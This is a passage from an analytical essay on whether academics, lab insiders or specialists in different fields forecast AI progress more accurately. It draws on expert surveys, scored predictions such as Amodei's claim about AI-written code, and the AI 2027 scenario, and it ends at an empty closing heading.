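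The laboratory trial offers some support for this. Participants obtained usable instructions for growing cells, but in another task the models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. By contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that people with limited training could use AI to perform computer-based tasks at or above expert level. The tasks differed in other ways, but the comparison suggests that physical work was part of the obstacle.

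Both errors occurred in biology, so they can't be explained simply by biologists being cautious and computer scientists optimistic. One error may have contributed to the other, because forecasters predicted the laboratory trial's results after o3 had matched the virologists, and some may have raised their expectations in response. This would have been a mistake if the test is a poor measure of how much a novice can do in a laboratory.

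The main reason to think the contrast is an accident is the small number of trials. Neither trial found a significant benefit on its main measure, so anyone who predicted a substantial one would have looked too optimistic. If METR's experts had made the same predictions about the two earlier coding experiments, the predictions would have been too high for one and too low for the other. Predictions of a trial's result can also be shown to be too high or too low as soon as the result is known, unlike the virology forecasts.

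The difference between capability and usefulness is probably real, since the benchmark errors recur across several studies and practical obstacles that tests leave out came up in both trials. But two trials with 2025 tools cannot show how large the difference is or whether it will last. They are a reason not to correct every expert forecast towards faster progress, because that would have made the forecasts for both trials less accurate.

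In Parry and colleagues' follow-up survey, forecasters who had learned the result gave a median prediction that 7% of the AI group would succeed if someone repeated the trial with 2026 models, rising to 11% in 2030. In a group of 77, 7% is five or six people. If many more than that succeed in a repeat trial, the experts will have underestimated a practical benefit as well, and the 2025 overestimates will look more like errors about timing.

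## How field and subfield shape predictions

Virologists gave the highest forecasts in the laboratory trial, while economists and machine-learning experts made almost the same prediction for METR's programmers. People in different fields may expect different things, and people who know an area may predict it more accurately. Opinion surveys can show whether groups disagree, but finding out which group was right requires scored forecasts.

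### Dates by field in the older surveys

The surveys that compare fields most directly were done between 2012 and 2019, before ChatGPT, so they show how far the groups differed then but not what they expect now.

Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They asked when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, a milestone they called HLMI. They also asked how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years after HLMI. ESPAI also uses the term HLMI, but its version is much harder to reach.

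| Group | Replies | Response rate | Median date for a 50% chance of HLMI | Median chance of far surpassing humans within 30 more years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 2048 | 60% |
| Participants in two conferences on AGI | 72 | 65% | 2040 | 90% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 | 10% | 2050 | 55% |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 | 29% | 2050 | 50% |

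Many of the philosophers were critical of claims that AI would progress easily, yet their date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was within two years of the dates from the Greek association and the most cited authors. The AGI group, most of whom did technical work aimed directly at general intelligence, gave a date eight to ten years earlier than the others. The groups differed much more about what would happen after HLMI.

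The AGI group also supplied 42% of the replies, and its median was 2040, the same as the whole sample's. If that figure is quoted as the view of AI experts, it largely reflects the views of people who had chosen to work on AGI.

Toby Walsh, an AI professor, suspected that AGI researchers were predisposed to expect high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) early. In early 2017, for *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh 2017), he used the same definition of HLMI to survey 200 researchers who had published at general AI conferences, 101 robotics researchers and 548 readers of a news article. The median dates were 2061 for the AI researchers, 2065 for the robotics researchers and 2039 for the readers. He also asked which of 70 occupations were at risk of automation within two decades. The AI researchers chose 31 on average and the robotics researchers 29, a difference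 that could easily be chance, while the readers chose between 36 and 37.

The readers had come to the survey through an article that discussed a program's victory over top poker players and how many jobs machines might take. This probably made them more likely to give early dates. Walsh concluded that the public's expectations might need dampening. But by the end of 2024, ESPAI's respondents gave 2042 for a harder definition, close to the readers' date. The experts' caution in 2017 was therefore no guarantee of better judgement, though this doesn't show that the readers were right.

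Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, tested the effect of conference attendance more formally. In the summer of 2018 they surveyed 119 people at two large conferences on machine learning and AI, ICML and IJCAI, and 45 at a smaller one on human-level AI. They asked when AI would be able to do 50%, 90% or 99% of the tasks people are paid to do. They estimated how the logarithm of each person's answer, in years, varied with conference, job, region and gender.

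Attendees of the human-level AI conference typically gave a little under half as many years as similar people at ICML or IJCAI for the arrival of a single system able to do 99% of tasks (coefficient −0.77; e^−0.77 ≈ 0.46). For AI able to do half of all tasks, they gave about 31% fewer years, but the evidence for any difference was weaker (*p* = 0.06). As in Müller and Bostrom's survey, people who work on general intelligence differed more from other respondents the further the question went beyond existing technology.

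Even so, the four traits together explained only about 6% to 16% of the variation in the dates. Knowing which conference people attended would help predict a group's average date, but would be of little use in predicting one professor's answer.

### Workplace and region

Working at a university seems to matter less than attending an AGI conference. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found no significant difference between academics and company founders on any of the five questions. For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed NeurIPS and ICML authors in late 2019. Among the 289 who gave dates for human-level AI, none of the following significantly predicted the answer: working in academia, citations, or which of the two conferences they had published at.

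Academics and company researchers may still disagree. The fullest model put academics' dates 19% further away, but a rough 95% interval runs from 16% nearer to 69% further. If a company researcher said 30 years, similar academics could plausibly average anywhere from 25 to 51. Zhang and colleagues also left subfield out of their model, so it does not distinguish computer vision researchers from language researchers.

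Forty-nine of ESPAI's 2016 respondents later gave new forecasts, and their combined date moved from 2062 to 2076, a shift that was not statistically significant. If chance can move the date for 49 people by 14 years, the ten-year gaps between Müller and Bostrom's groups, two of which had fewer than 30 members, are weak evidence that the groups differ.

Where people studied has mattered more than most measures of expertise. In the 2016 round of ESPAI, Grace and colleagues found that respondents with first degrees from Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, while those with first degrees from North America expected it in 74. They note that the median date from their machine-learning researchers was 2057, within eight years of the dates from both of Walsh's expert groups. The definitions differed, which could hide a larger disagreement, but the observed difference is still much smaller than the 44-year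 regional gap. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that respondents who had studied in Asia gave a date 11 years earlier than all other respondents. Zhang and colleagues found a regional difference in the same direction, but they note that none of their significant results would survive a correction for multiple comparisons.

ESPAI's NeurIPS and ICML respondents gave forecasts close to those of its full sample, which also suggests that field matters little. But a conference is a crude measure of what someone studies, since NeurIPS alone accepts papers on language, vision, robotics, neuroscience and the mathematics of learning.

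### Will current methods be enough?

Researchers may disagree more about how AI will advance than about when. In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published the *AAAI 2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*, which included a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. In the survey, 76% of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI.

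AAAI's members work on planning, search, logic and multi-agent systems as well as machine learning. Many of these areas have their own methods, which language models might replace or absorb. The overall figure of 76% does not show whether the scepticism came mainly from researchers in those areas.

The figure also doesn't show that researchers think AGI is far away. Someone may think that scaling will fail and still expect new ideas to succeed within ten years. In the Cybernews poll, at least about 15% of the researchers must have said both that AGI was no more than five years away and that it would take a fundamental breakthrough. The meaning of "current approaches" also shifts, because developers change how they train models every year, so a researcher could later say either that scaling had worked or that a new method had been needed.

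This community was already sceptical in 2016. Walsh describes a survey that year in which the computer scientist Oren Etzioni asked AAAI Fellows when machines would be much smarter than the best humans in practically every field. Of the 80 who replied, 67.5% said it would take more than 25 years and 25% said it would never happen. The questions in the two surveys differ too much to show whether opinion has changed.

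### Economists and people who work on AI

Karger and colleagues provide the best recent comparison between academics from one field and people who work closely with AI. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. They usually combine the company staff and policy researchers as "AI experts". The table gives each group's median forecast of average annual US economic growth over the five years up to each date.

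| Group | To 2030, overall | To 2050, overall | To 2030, if AI progress is rapid | To 2050, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

The groups nearly agree about economic growth to 2030. The economists also took AI progress seriously, giving on average a 61% chance to moderate or rapid progress by 2030, compared with 55% among the superforecasters. The largest gap between economists and AI experts is 1.8 percentage points, for growth to 2050 after rapid AI progress. That gap would make a big difference to living standards, but the economists were very unsure of their forecasts. Their median 10th and 90th percentiles for the same growth rate were 1% and 7%. LEAP also found small differences between professions.

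Karger and colleagues used a variance decomposition, which splits the spread of forecasts into parts due to different causes, and found that beliefs about the economy accounted for more of the disagreement in their survey than beliefs about the pace of AI. To take an invented example, suppose two economists agree that growth will be 3.5% if AI progress is rapid and 2.5% otherwise. One gives rapid progress a 5% chance and the other 25%, so their overall forecasts are 2.55% and 2.75%. Two other economists both give it a 14% chance and also expect 2.5% growth otherwise, but one thinks rapid progress would bring growth of 1.5% and the other 6%. Their overall forecasts are about 2.4% and 3.0%, three times as far apart as the first pair's.

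The conclusion is less secure for 2050 because the scenarios describe AI only up to 2030. Two people who agree that progress to 2030 will be rapid may disagree about whether it will stop or continue over the following 20 years. Their growth forecasts would then differ partly because of their views on AI, even though the disagreement would appear to be about economics.

Only 147 of the 4,866 invited experts completed the survey, which took about eight hours, and just two of the 69 economists in the final sample came from the list of especially well-known economists. Reweighting the economists' responses by experience and region changed the results little. But the sample included few company staff, so it is hard to say how far the wider industry would agree with them.

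Given this result, adding an AI specialist to a government's panel of economists probably won't change the panel's median growth forecast for 2030 much, but it might change what the panel considers possible by 2050.

### Does knowing an area improve accuracy?

None of this shows whose forecasts are better. The most relevant research comes from politics and the social sciences.

For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock asked political experts to make forecasts about countries and subjects both inside and outside their specialities, and they were hardly more accurate inside them. A moderate amount of knowledge helped, but deep specialisation added little. The least accurate forecasts tended to be long-range ones by specialists who held extreme views and explained events through one big idea. This study is the most similar to AGI forecasting because it used probabilities and many of the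 outcomes were years away. In Tetlock's later work, however, specialists did have an advantage in forecasts about nuclear weapons.

Grace and colleagues argued in 2017 that AI might be more predictable than politics. Individual breakthroughs are hard to foresee, but long-term progress in fields such as computer hardware, genomics and solar energy has been impressively regular, and AI experts could use similar trends in their forecasts. This seems right for benchmarks. But a regular trend helps anyone who can extrapolate it, so it's a better reason to consult the data than a specialist.

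DellaVigna and Pope (2018), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, tested academics on a much narrower problem. They paid people online to press two keys alternately, under 15 different incentives, and asked 208 academics to predict how much effort each incentive would produce. An academic's field, rank and citations were unrelated to accuracy. The academics predicted the amounts better than non-experts did, but were no better at ordering the incentives by effort. The average forecast was more accurate than 96% of the individual academics' forecasts.

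Those results apply most naturally to predictions of AI experiments. Field seems to have mattered little in METR's first trial too, but averaging the experts' forecasts did not correct their errors there, because the errors went in the same direction. An experiment on key presses is also very weak evidence about whether a computer scientist can predict when AGI will arrive.

*Insights into the Accuracy of Social Scientists' Forecasts of Societal Change* (Grossmann et al., 2023) offers more encouraging evidence for specialists. Teams of social scientists received past data on subjects such as political polarisation, life satisfaction and prejudice, and made monthly forecasts for the following year. One tournament had 86 teams and another had 120. On average, the social scientists did no better than simple statistical models or the combined forecasts of the public. However, teams with expertise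 in the subject they were forecasting were more accurate than teams without it. Teams that used simple models and relied on past data were also more accurate.

The two findings are compatible because specialists can be more accurate than other social scientists without beating a simple rule. Suppose the rule misses by four points, specialists by four and other social scientists by six. The specialists know something the others don't, but a government could get the same accuracy by applying the rule in a spreadsheet. AI benchmarks, like these tournaments, have past data to extrapolate, but benchmark scores usually move much faster than public attitudes, and a single new model can break the trend.

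There is little evidence from AI itself. The experts' lead on XPT's AI questions could reflect optimism as well as knowledge. Zhang and colleagues found that their 2019 respondents gave 2024 as the median date for AI to outperform professional testers on all Atari games. Five or six months after the survey, DeepMind published a system that Zhang and colleagues credit with doing so. All the respondents were machine-learning researchers, so even people working fairly close to the subject made a large error. But by Zhang and colleagues' count, only two of the 2016 survey's milestones had been met by the start of 2022, while the respondents' forecasts implied about four, so underestimating progress was not the general pattern.

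Forecasts scored by subfield would settle the question if language researchers and vision researchers answered the same questions about both areas. Zhang and colleagues said they intended to score their respondents as more milestones were resolved, but they averaged only 37 forecasts per milestone, so each subfield would contain only a handful of people.

### Why a specialist might be wrong

Suppose that in 2021 a researcher who studies mathematical reasoning estimates the chance that AI will pass a difficult exam within three years. She identifies four obstacles: AI systems misread problems, make arithmetic mistakes, lose track of long arguments and fail to notice their own errors. She thinks specialised research has an even chance of solving each one. If all four must be solved and the chances are independent, her estimate is 0.5⁴, or about 6%.

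But a larger general language model might overcome all four obstacles together. If there is a separate 30% chance of this, the probability that AI passes becomes

1 − (0.94 × 0.70) ≈ 34%

The researcher may have been right about every obstacle and still have given a forecast more than five times too low, because she left out one way around them. But if the general model had only a 5% chance of succeeding, the total chance would be about 11%, and an outsider who confidently predicted success would be further off than she was.

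The MATH benchmark's creators thought that better algorithms might be needed, but the big jump in scores came from Minerva, a general language model that Google had trained further on scientific and mathematical text.

A forecast like the researcher's 6% has at least four possible explanations. She may notice obstacles in her own area that she would overlook elsewhere, or she may misjudge what general methods can do. She may have chosen her subfield because she already doubted general methods, or her career may depend on specialised ones. These explanations call for different remedies, so it matters which one the evidence supports.

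Researchers seem to think their own work is hard to automate. Grace and colleagues report that respondents to ESPAI's 2016 round expected it to become feasible to automate surgeons' work in 31 to 46 years, depending on where the respondent had studied, and AI researchers' work in 80 to 124 years. When respondents in 2023 named an occupation likely to be among the last to become automatable, they most often named one in computing and mathematics.

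This is only indirect evidence that specialists exaggerate the obstacles they know. Grace and colleagues did not ask surgeons the same questions, and AI research may really be harder to automate than surgery. The 2023 respondents also expected AI to be able to install the wiring in a new house in 17 years and to research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper in 19. That small gap does not suggest that they regarded their own work as uniquely difficult. XPT's specialists were also optimistic about their own technologies, which is the opposite of what we would expect if specialists exaggerated the obstacles they know.

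Forecasts for MATH and several other benchmarks were far too low, which is direct evidence that forecasters misjudged general methods. But there is no direct evidence that specialists misjudged these methods more than other people did. Most of Hypermind's forecasters were not AI researchers, and XPT's superforecasters did worse than its experts.

Researchers also recognize the importance of computing power. ESPAI's 2023 respondents thought that a smaller fall in the cost of computing would have slowed the previous decade's progress more than halving either researchers' effort or progress in algorithms. In 2018, Gruetzemacher and colleagues told respondents that the computation used to train leading systems had been doubling every 3.5 months. By their analysis, respondents gave more than a 75% chance that this would continue for ten years. That would multiply the computation by about 20 billion,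 a figure the respondents almost certainly did not work out. They seem to have overestimated the growth of computing, so if they expected too little from it, the error must lie in how they translated it into capabilities.

Surveys show that people at AGI conferences give earlier dates, but not whether their beliefs led them there or changed through attending and working with like-minded colleagues. Choice of method does not seem to be connected with dates in the way that choice of goal is. Müller and Bostrom asked respondents which research approaches would contribute most to HLMI and found no relevant correlation with when they expected it. Sarma and colleagues' suggestion that the field attracts optimists is also untested. Testing it would require recording students' forecasts before they chose a speciality and again several years later.

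The evidence on professional commitments is weaker still. Surveys have not found a clear difference between academics' and company researchers' forecasts, which we would expect if employers' interests strongly influenced them. Intellectual commitments are harder to measure. The 2018 human-level AI conference included researchers working on brain-inspired designs and on combining neural networks with logic, both of which compete with training larger models. Its attendees still gave earlier dates than people at the mainstream conferences. Commitment to a rival method therefore does not necessarily make someone expect AI to arrive late, though it could make them doubt that current methods will succeed, which is what AAAI asked about.

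The closest direct evidence is Tetlock's finding about experts devoted to one big idea, and it comes from politics. A good test for AI would randomly offer some researchers a substantial reward for accuracy and others a flat fee. If the reward brought rival schools' forecasts closer together, researchers' commitments were probably affecting what they said. If the forecasts stayed equally far apart, the researchers were more likely saying what they believed, though they could still have come to believe it for professional reasons.

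## What academics cannot see, and whether insiders forecast better

Surveys have found no clear difference between the dates that academics and company researchers give for advanced AI. This is a little surprising, because staff at frontier labs can see evidence that academics cannot. That evidence may help less than expected, or too few of the people who have it may answer surveys, as seems to be the case in ESPAI.

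### What stays inside the labs

The gap is partly financial. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive recalls measuring, around 2019, how models improved with more computation and data. Training those models cost $1,000 to $10,000, which he called an academic grant budget. By March 2025, when he spoke, companies were moving towards training costs of $1 billion and even $10 billion, so academics can't repeat the experiment at today's scale.

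Amodei also said that until recently only three to five companies, all American, could produce frontier models, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek had just joined them. By his rough count, universities produce none of the strongest models.

Academics therefore depend on what companies disclose, and companies disclose very little about large training runs. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) guesses that no company had trained a model with substantially more computation than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. The guess comes with "extremely wide uncertainty", even though it was made by people who study AI progress for a living. Knowing about a disappointing run would be very useful to a forecaster, since it might show that larger models had stopped improving as expected, but a lab has little reason to announce one.

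Labs also keep many of their methods secret. Sarma and colleagues note that this makes improvements in training efficiency hard to forecast. They add that the labs own the best evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research, such as logs of code changes and internal productivity figures.

Planned computing power is easier to follow because companies announce data centres and report their spending to investors. Sarma and colleagues put the annual AI infrastructure spending of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta at more than $300 billion. Outsiders can see these totals, but they usually can't see how a company will divide its computing power among training new models, running experiments and serving customers.

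Even published scores can mislead outsiders. Sarma and colleagues describe how Meta submitted a specially tuned version of Llama 4 Maverick to a public leaderboard but released a substantially different one. OpenAI funded the FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of its problems and solutions, but the mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced o3's score.

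### How long the lead is

Insiders' lead in access to unreleased models sometimes seems to be quite short. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, two months and 12 days after Opus 4.5. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's article guessed that Opus 4.6 had not been available inside the company when Opus 4.5 came out. If so, Anthropic's staff had the newer model for at most about ten weeks before the public did. The reader estimated the typical lead for coding agents at about one month.

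Outsiders may also have the same model as a lab but not know what the lab's staff can do with it. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's Claude Code, had let AI write all of his code for more than two months. He was using Opus 4.5, which outsiders could also use, so the lab was about two months ahead in experience with it.

Publication delays can put academics as far behind as secrecy does. In February, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote in the second *International AI Safety Report* that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By 20 April, the longest 80% time horizon on METR's tasks was 1.5 hours. The two figures may not use the same standard of reliability, but a professor who relied on the February report would probably have been well behind the public record by spring.

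### When a few months' lead helps

Suppose lab staff see new results three months before everyone else, and both groups forecast a benchmark score 12 months away. The staff have to predict only nine months of unseen progress. If each month brings independent surprises of similar size, the typical error grows with the square root of the time left, so the lead reduces it by about 13%:

1 − √(9 ÷ 12) ≈ 0.13

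For a forecast about the end of 2040, some 168 months away, the same lead reduces the error by less than 1%:

1 − √(165 ÷ 168) ≈ 0.01

The calculation assumes that insiders know only where AI will be in three months. Knowing that the trend is about to change would help them much more, and could matter for decades. The trend might change, for example, because a new method works unusually well or because AI has begun to do much of a lab's research.

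The best historical example is the pattern Amodei described, that models keep improving as developers add computation and data. It gave him and his colleagues a reason to expect large advances years before they happened. But they discovered it with models that a university could have afforded, and they published a paper on it in January 2020. Anyone could have used it after that, though many people did not believe it would continue.

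People with inside access to labs still disagree about the long term. Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* collects forecasts from many people who work or have worked at leading labs. Anthropic expected what it calls powerful AI by early 2027. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, put AGI about a decade away. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, gave five to twenty years for AI that learns as well as a person. The definitions differ, but probably not enough to explain such a range. Sarma and colleagues also observe that people in the same organisation, looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines.

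For shorter forecasts, public trends may already contain much of what insiders know. Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted in 2025 that models would work autonomously for full eight-hour days by mid-2026. An outsider could have made nearly the same forecast from METR's public trend. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in late 2025 at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, extends that trend to the end of 2026 and arrives at a time horizon of 16 hours at 50% success and three hours at 80%. If the horizon doubles every six or seven months, the trend passes eight hours at 50% success around the middle of 2026.

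METR's record reached 3.1 hours at 80% success on 8 May 2026, almost eight months ahead of that extrapolation. If the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons stayed roughly the same, the model could also complete 16-hour tasks about half the time. In that case, Schrittwieser was right if he meant 50% success, but he was wrong if he meant 80%. Under either reading, an outsider extrapolating from a public graph would have forecast about as well.

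### Amodei's prediction about code

Amodei made his best-known short-term prediction at the Council on Foreign Relations on 10 March 2025. Speaking of a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code", he said "I think we'll be there in three to six months", which meant by 10 September 2025 at the latest. He added that in 12 months "we may be in a world where AI is writing essentially all ...". People often repeat this second statement without the word "may", although he presented it only as a possibility.

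Amodei did not say whose code he meant, but he was answering a question about employment, so the natural reading is programming in general. On that reading, he was far off. After the six months had passed, The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot to grade the prediction. Using industry surveys, it estimated that AI generated about 40% of all code and 20–25% of the code that went into production, and it gave Amodei an F. A chatbot's estimate is weak evidence, but it would have to be far too low for the prediction to have been right.

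Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* uses a more generous reading of the prediction and looks only at Anthropic. It estimates that, seven months after the prediction, AI was writing about half of the lines that the company's staff merged into shared code. A minority of teams were at about 90%. The company-wide share might have been closer to 90% if the count had included all useful code, including scripts run only once.

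Amodei nevertheless told an interviewer that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, before adding that it held "on many teams". Many articles repeated only the first part.

The Redwood Research article interpreted Amodei as giving the event about a 65% chance within six months. On the Anthropic-only reading, that gives a Brier score of 0.65², or 0.42, which is worse than the 0.25 for answering 50%. The writer, an outsider, had expected the prediction to fail and estimated that a full forecast would have beaten Amodei's by a little over one bit. One bit means giving twice the probability to what happened, so the writer would have put the chance of failure slightly above 70%, compared with Amodei's implied 35%. That would give a Brier score of about 0.09. However, this forecast was reconstructed after the fact, and the writer had talked privately with Anthropic employees.

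The error may have been mainly in the timing. The author expected Anthropic to need 9 to 15 months to reach 90%, and in January 2026, the tenth month, Cherny said that AI was writing "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. His claim was informal, he runs the product in question, and Redwood Research had judged a similar claim by an Anthropic employee to be false a few months earlier. A year after the prediction, Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) concluded that Amodei had not been exactly right but had mostly oversimplified.

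This result counts against the idea that insiders forecast better. Private information should help most with a prediction like this one, which came due within six months and concerned something Amodei could ask his own staff to measure. He was right that the share would rise quickly, but an outsider could also have guessed that.

The share of code written by AI is not a very good measure of progress. Redwood Research notes that Anthropic's employees estimated that AI made them only 20–40% faster at a time when it probably wrote most of their committed code. AI can add many lines that nobody would otherwise have bothered to write.

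### The larger forecast behind it

Anthropic's official forecast is much bolder. In March 2025 it told the White House science office that it expected powerful AI, which would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. That same month, Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that such models were two, three or "maybe four years" away, and put his confidence at 70 or 80%. His range runs to early 2029, so the arrival of powerful AI in 2028 would fit his forecast but not the official one.

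The Redwood Research essay gives powerful AI by early 2027 a chance of about 6%, and would treat Anthropic's forecast as clearly false if no such system existed by the start of July 2027. It assumes that Anthropic meant a probability of around 50%. On those figures, a miss would favour the outsider's forecast by less than two to one (94% against 50%), while a hit would favour Anthropic's by more than eight to one (50% against 6%). A miss would therefore be weaker evidence about whom to trust than many commentators will probably claim.

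In a later interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei said that AI had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two", though he might not have predicted the specific direction of code. His general expectation of rapid progress has held up well, but a two-year margin is very large for a forecast that looks only two years ahead.

### A target that OpenAI set for itself

OpenAI seems to have had a cleaner success. Its chief executive said in October 2025 that the company aimed to have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 (Harvey, 2025, *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*). In early September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the goal "according to our measurements". It defined the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher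 a few days.

The definition uses the word "can" without specifying a success rate, so a system that completes one in ten such tasks fits it as well as one that completes nine in ten. It also doesn't specify how much direction people may give, so whether a system qualifies depends heavily on where the company draws the line.

OpenAI chose the target, assigned people and computing power to it and judged the result. Meeting it is evidence that the company can plan its own work about a year ahead, which is an advantage over a professor guessing the same date. It is much weaker evidence that OpenAI can predict progress it does not control, such as a rival's models or the effect of AI on employment. Its next target, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, is a harder test.

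Outsiders also can't measure how long OpenAI had the capability before announcing it, because they don't know when the system first met the company's standard.

### AI 2027

AI 2027 is a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over coding and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. His co-authors included people from outside the labs, such as Scott Alexander, who had graded ESPAI's milestones in 2023. The scenario is therefore a test of a mixed team led by a former insider.

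In early 2026 the AI Futures Project compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened. It estimated that progress on the measurable predictions had been about 65% as fast as predicted, so a change expected to take 12 months would take about 18. The table shows some of the individual results.

| Measure | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
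| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The 65% figure depends on how the results are combined. The mean across the individual predictions is 75%, and the median is 84%. The authors prefer the lower figure because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which was mostly on pace and would otherwise dominate the average. It is reassuring that they chose the method that makes their own record look worse. They also judged that most of the scenario's qualitative predictions were on pace, but those are easier to grade generously.

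A forecast's grade can change depending on which curve is used. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the forecasters' 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they originally published, which contained an error.

Progress at about 65% of the pace AI 2027 predicted is a substantial miss for a scenario whose main claim is a date. At that pace, the rapid advance from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. AI 2027's revised estimate, which also allows for slower growth in computing power and staff, is between mid-2028 and mid-2030. But outsiders made some of the same mistakes. Respondents to a separate forecasting survey expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, and the result was 81%. They also underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two, whereas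 AI 2027 was close.

Results at the end of 2026 should allow a much clearer comparison. At AI 2027's pace, the 80% time horizon would by then be about three working weeks, or 120 hours, while LEAP's median expert predicted 3.4 hours. LEAP's experts had more information because they answered a year later, but the forecasts differ by a factor of 35, so the outcome should show which was closer unless the tasks become too easy to measure the time horizon.

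### Predictions by named academics

The most famous failed prediction by an academic is probably Geoffrey Hinton's. In 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still train and employ radiologists. Hinton was a professor at Toronto but also worked at Google, so his error can't be counted simply against academics. He also based advice about a whole profession on a claim about reading scans, though radiologists do much more than that.

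Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a prominent critic of language models, has done better with some specific predictions. He predicted that by the end of 2025 no single system would solve more than four tasks on a list he wrote with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher. Taylor judged him correct, since AI could perhaps do one of them. Brundage predicted that AI capable of causing a very serious incident would probably arrive in 2025, which Taylor judged likely false.

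Marcus gave no probability, so it is hard to judge how much credit he deserves. If nearly everyone expected AI to complete fewer than five of the tasks, his forecast was easy to get right. Transformer's *The worst (and funniest) AI takes of 2025* (2025) also features him, alongside Mark Zuckerberg and AI 2027, so how accurate he looks for the year depends heavily on which of his statements one picks.

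In *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, Cal Newport, a computer science professor at Georgetown, argues that the agents company leaders promised for 2025 did not transform work outside programming. In one of his examples, ChatGPT Agent spent 14 minutes failing to choose an item from a drop-down menu. His criticism of the promises is fair, but he made it after the year was over, so it doesn't show that academics had predicted the year better than company leaders did.

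Jacob Steinhardt's forecasts for MATH and MMLU are much less famous than Hinton's remark, but they are better evidence of how well an academic can forecast, because he registered probabilities in advance and reported both results.

### Why famous predictions mislead

People remember bold predictions, especially those that failed badly. Suppose 100 lab employees and 100 academics forecast a benchmark score, and 90 people in each group say 55%. Of the rest, the employees say 90% and the academics say 20%. The actual score is 60%. If journalists quote only the boldest forecasters, readers will conclude that insiders guessed 30 points too high and academics 40 points too low, although 90 people in each group were off by only five.

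Taylor's collection has this problem, as she acknowledges. She graded 12 predictions about 2025, and by her verdicts nine overestimated AI progress. But people who make striking short-term predictions are more likely to expect striking progress. Among the forecasters, Amodei and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, are the clearest lab leaders, and Marcus is the clearest academic. This sample can't be used to compare the two professions.

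Some forecasters also push back their dates as their predictions come due. In 2024, Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. Taylor judged this mostly false. In 2025, Musk said that digital superintelligence might arrive that year and would otherwise come the next year "for sure". Someone who keeps making this prediction may eventually be right, and people may then remember only the last version.

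### Incentives on both sides

A company that predicts rapid progress can more easily attract investors, recruits and attention. Sarma and colleagues point out that the firms that invest the most are often those with the boldest forecasts, so their spending doesn't independently confirm the forecasts. A firm may also spend heavily because it fears falling behind, even if it doubts that AGI is near. Redwood Research argues that Amodei had an incentive to suggest both that his prediction had come true and that AI was advancing quickly.

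Companies also have reasons to be cautious in their forecasts. Anthropic wants governments to trust its warnings, and a series of failed forecasts would make that harder. Claims of rapid progress can also invite regulation. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that when OpenAI described how AI was speeding up its research, its chief scientist called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. Warnings can also advertise a powerful product, but that motive doesn't easily explain a request for binding rules.

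Career incentives can bias academics' forecasts too. A professor known for arguing that language models are a dead end would be embarrassed to predict their success, and one who studies catastrophic risks may find it easier to raise money if advanced AI seems close. Some academics also receive funding from frontier labs or hope to work for them. These incentives push in different directions, so there is no obvious way to correct academic forecasts as a whole.

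Academics can also avoid being wrong by committing to very little. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress to 2030 will slow or plateau, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. That may well be the right answer for a report that has to represent over 100 experts. But no outcome could contradict it, whereas a chief executive who names a date can be proved wrong.

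This evidence doesn't show how large either bias is. Amodei may simply have been too enthusiastic about a tool he saw improving every week. In LEAP, where members can win prizes for accuracy, industry and academic forecasts were similar. This suggests that some of the apparent gap comes from who speaks in public, though few of LEAP's industry members work at frontier labs.

### What would settle the question

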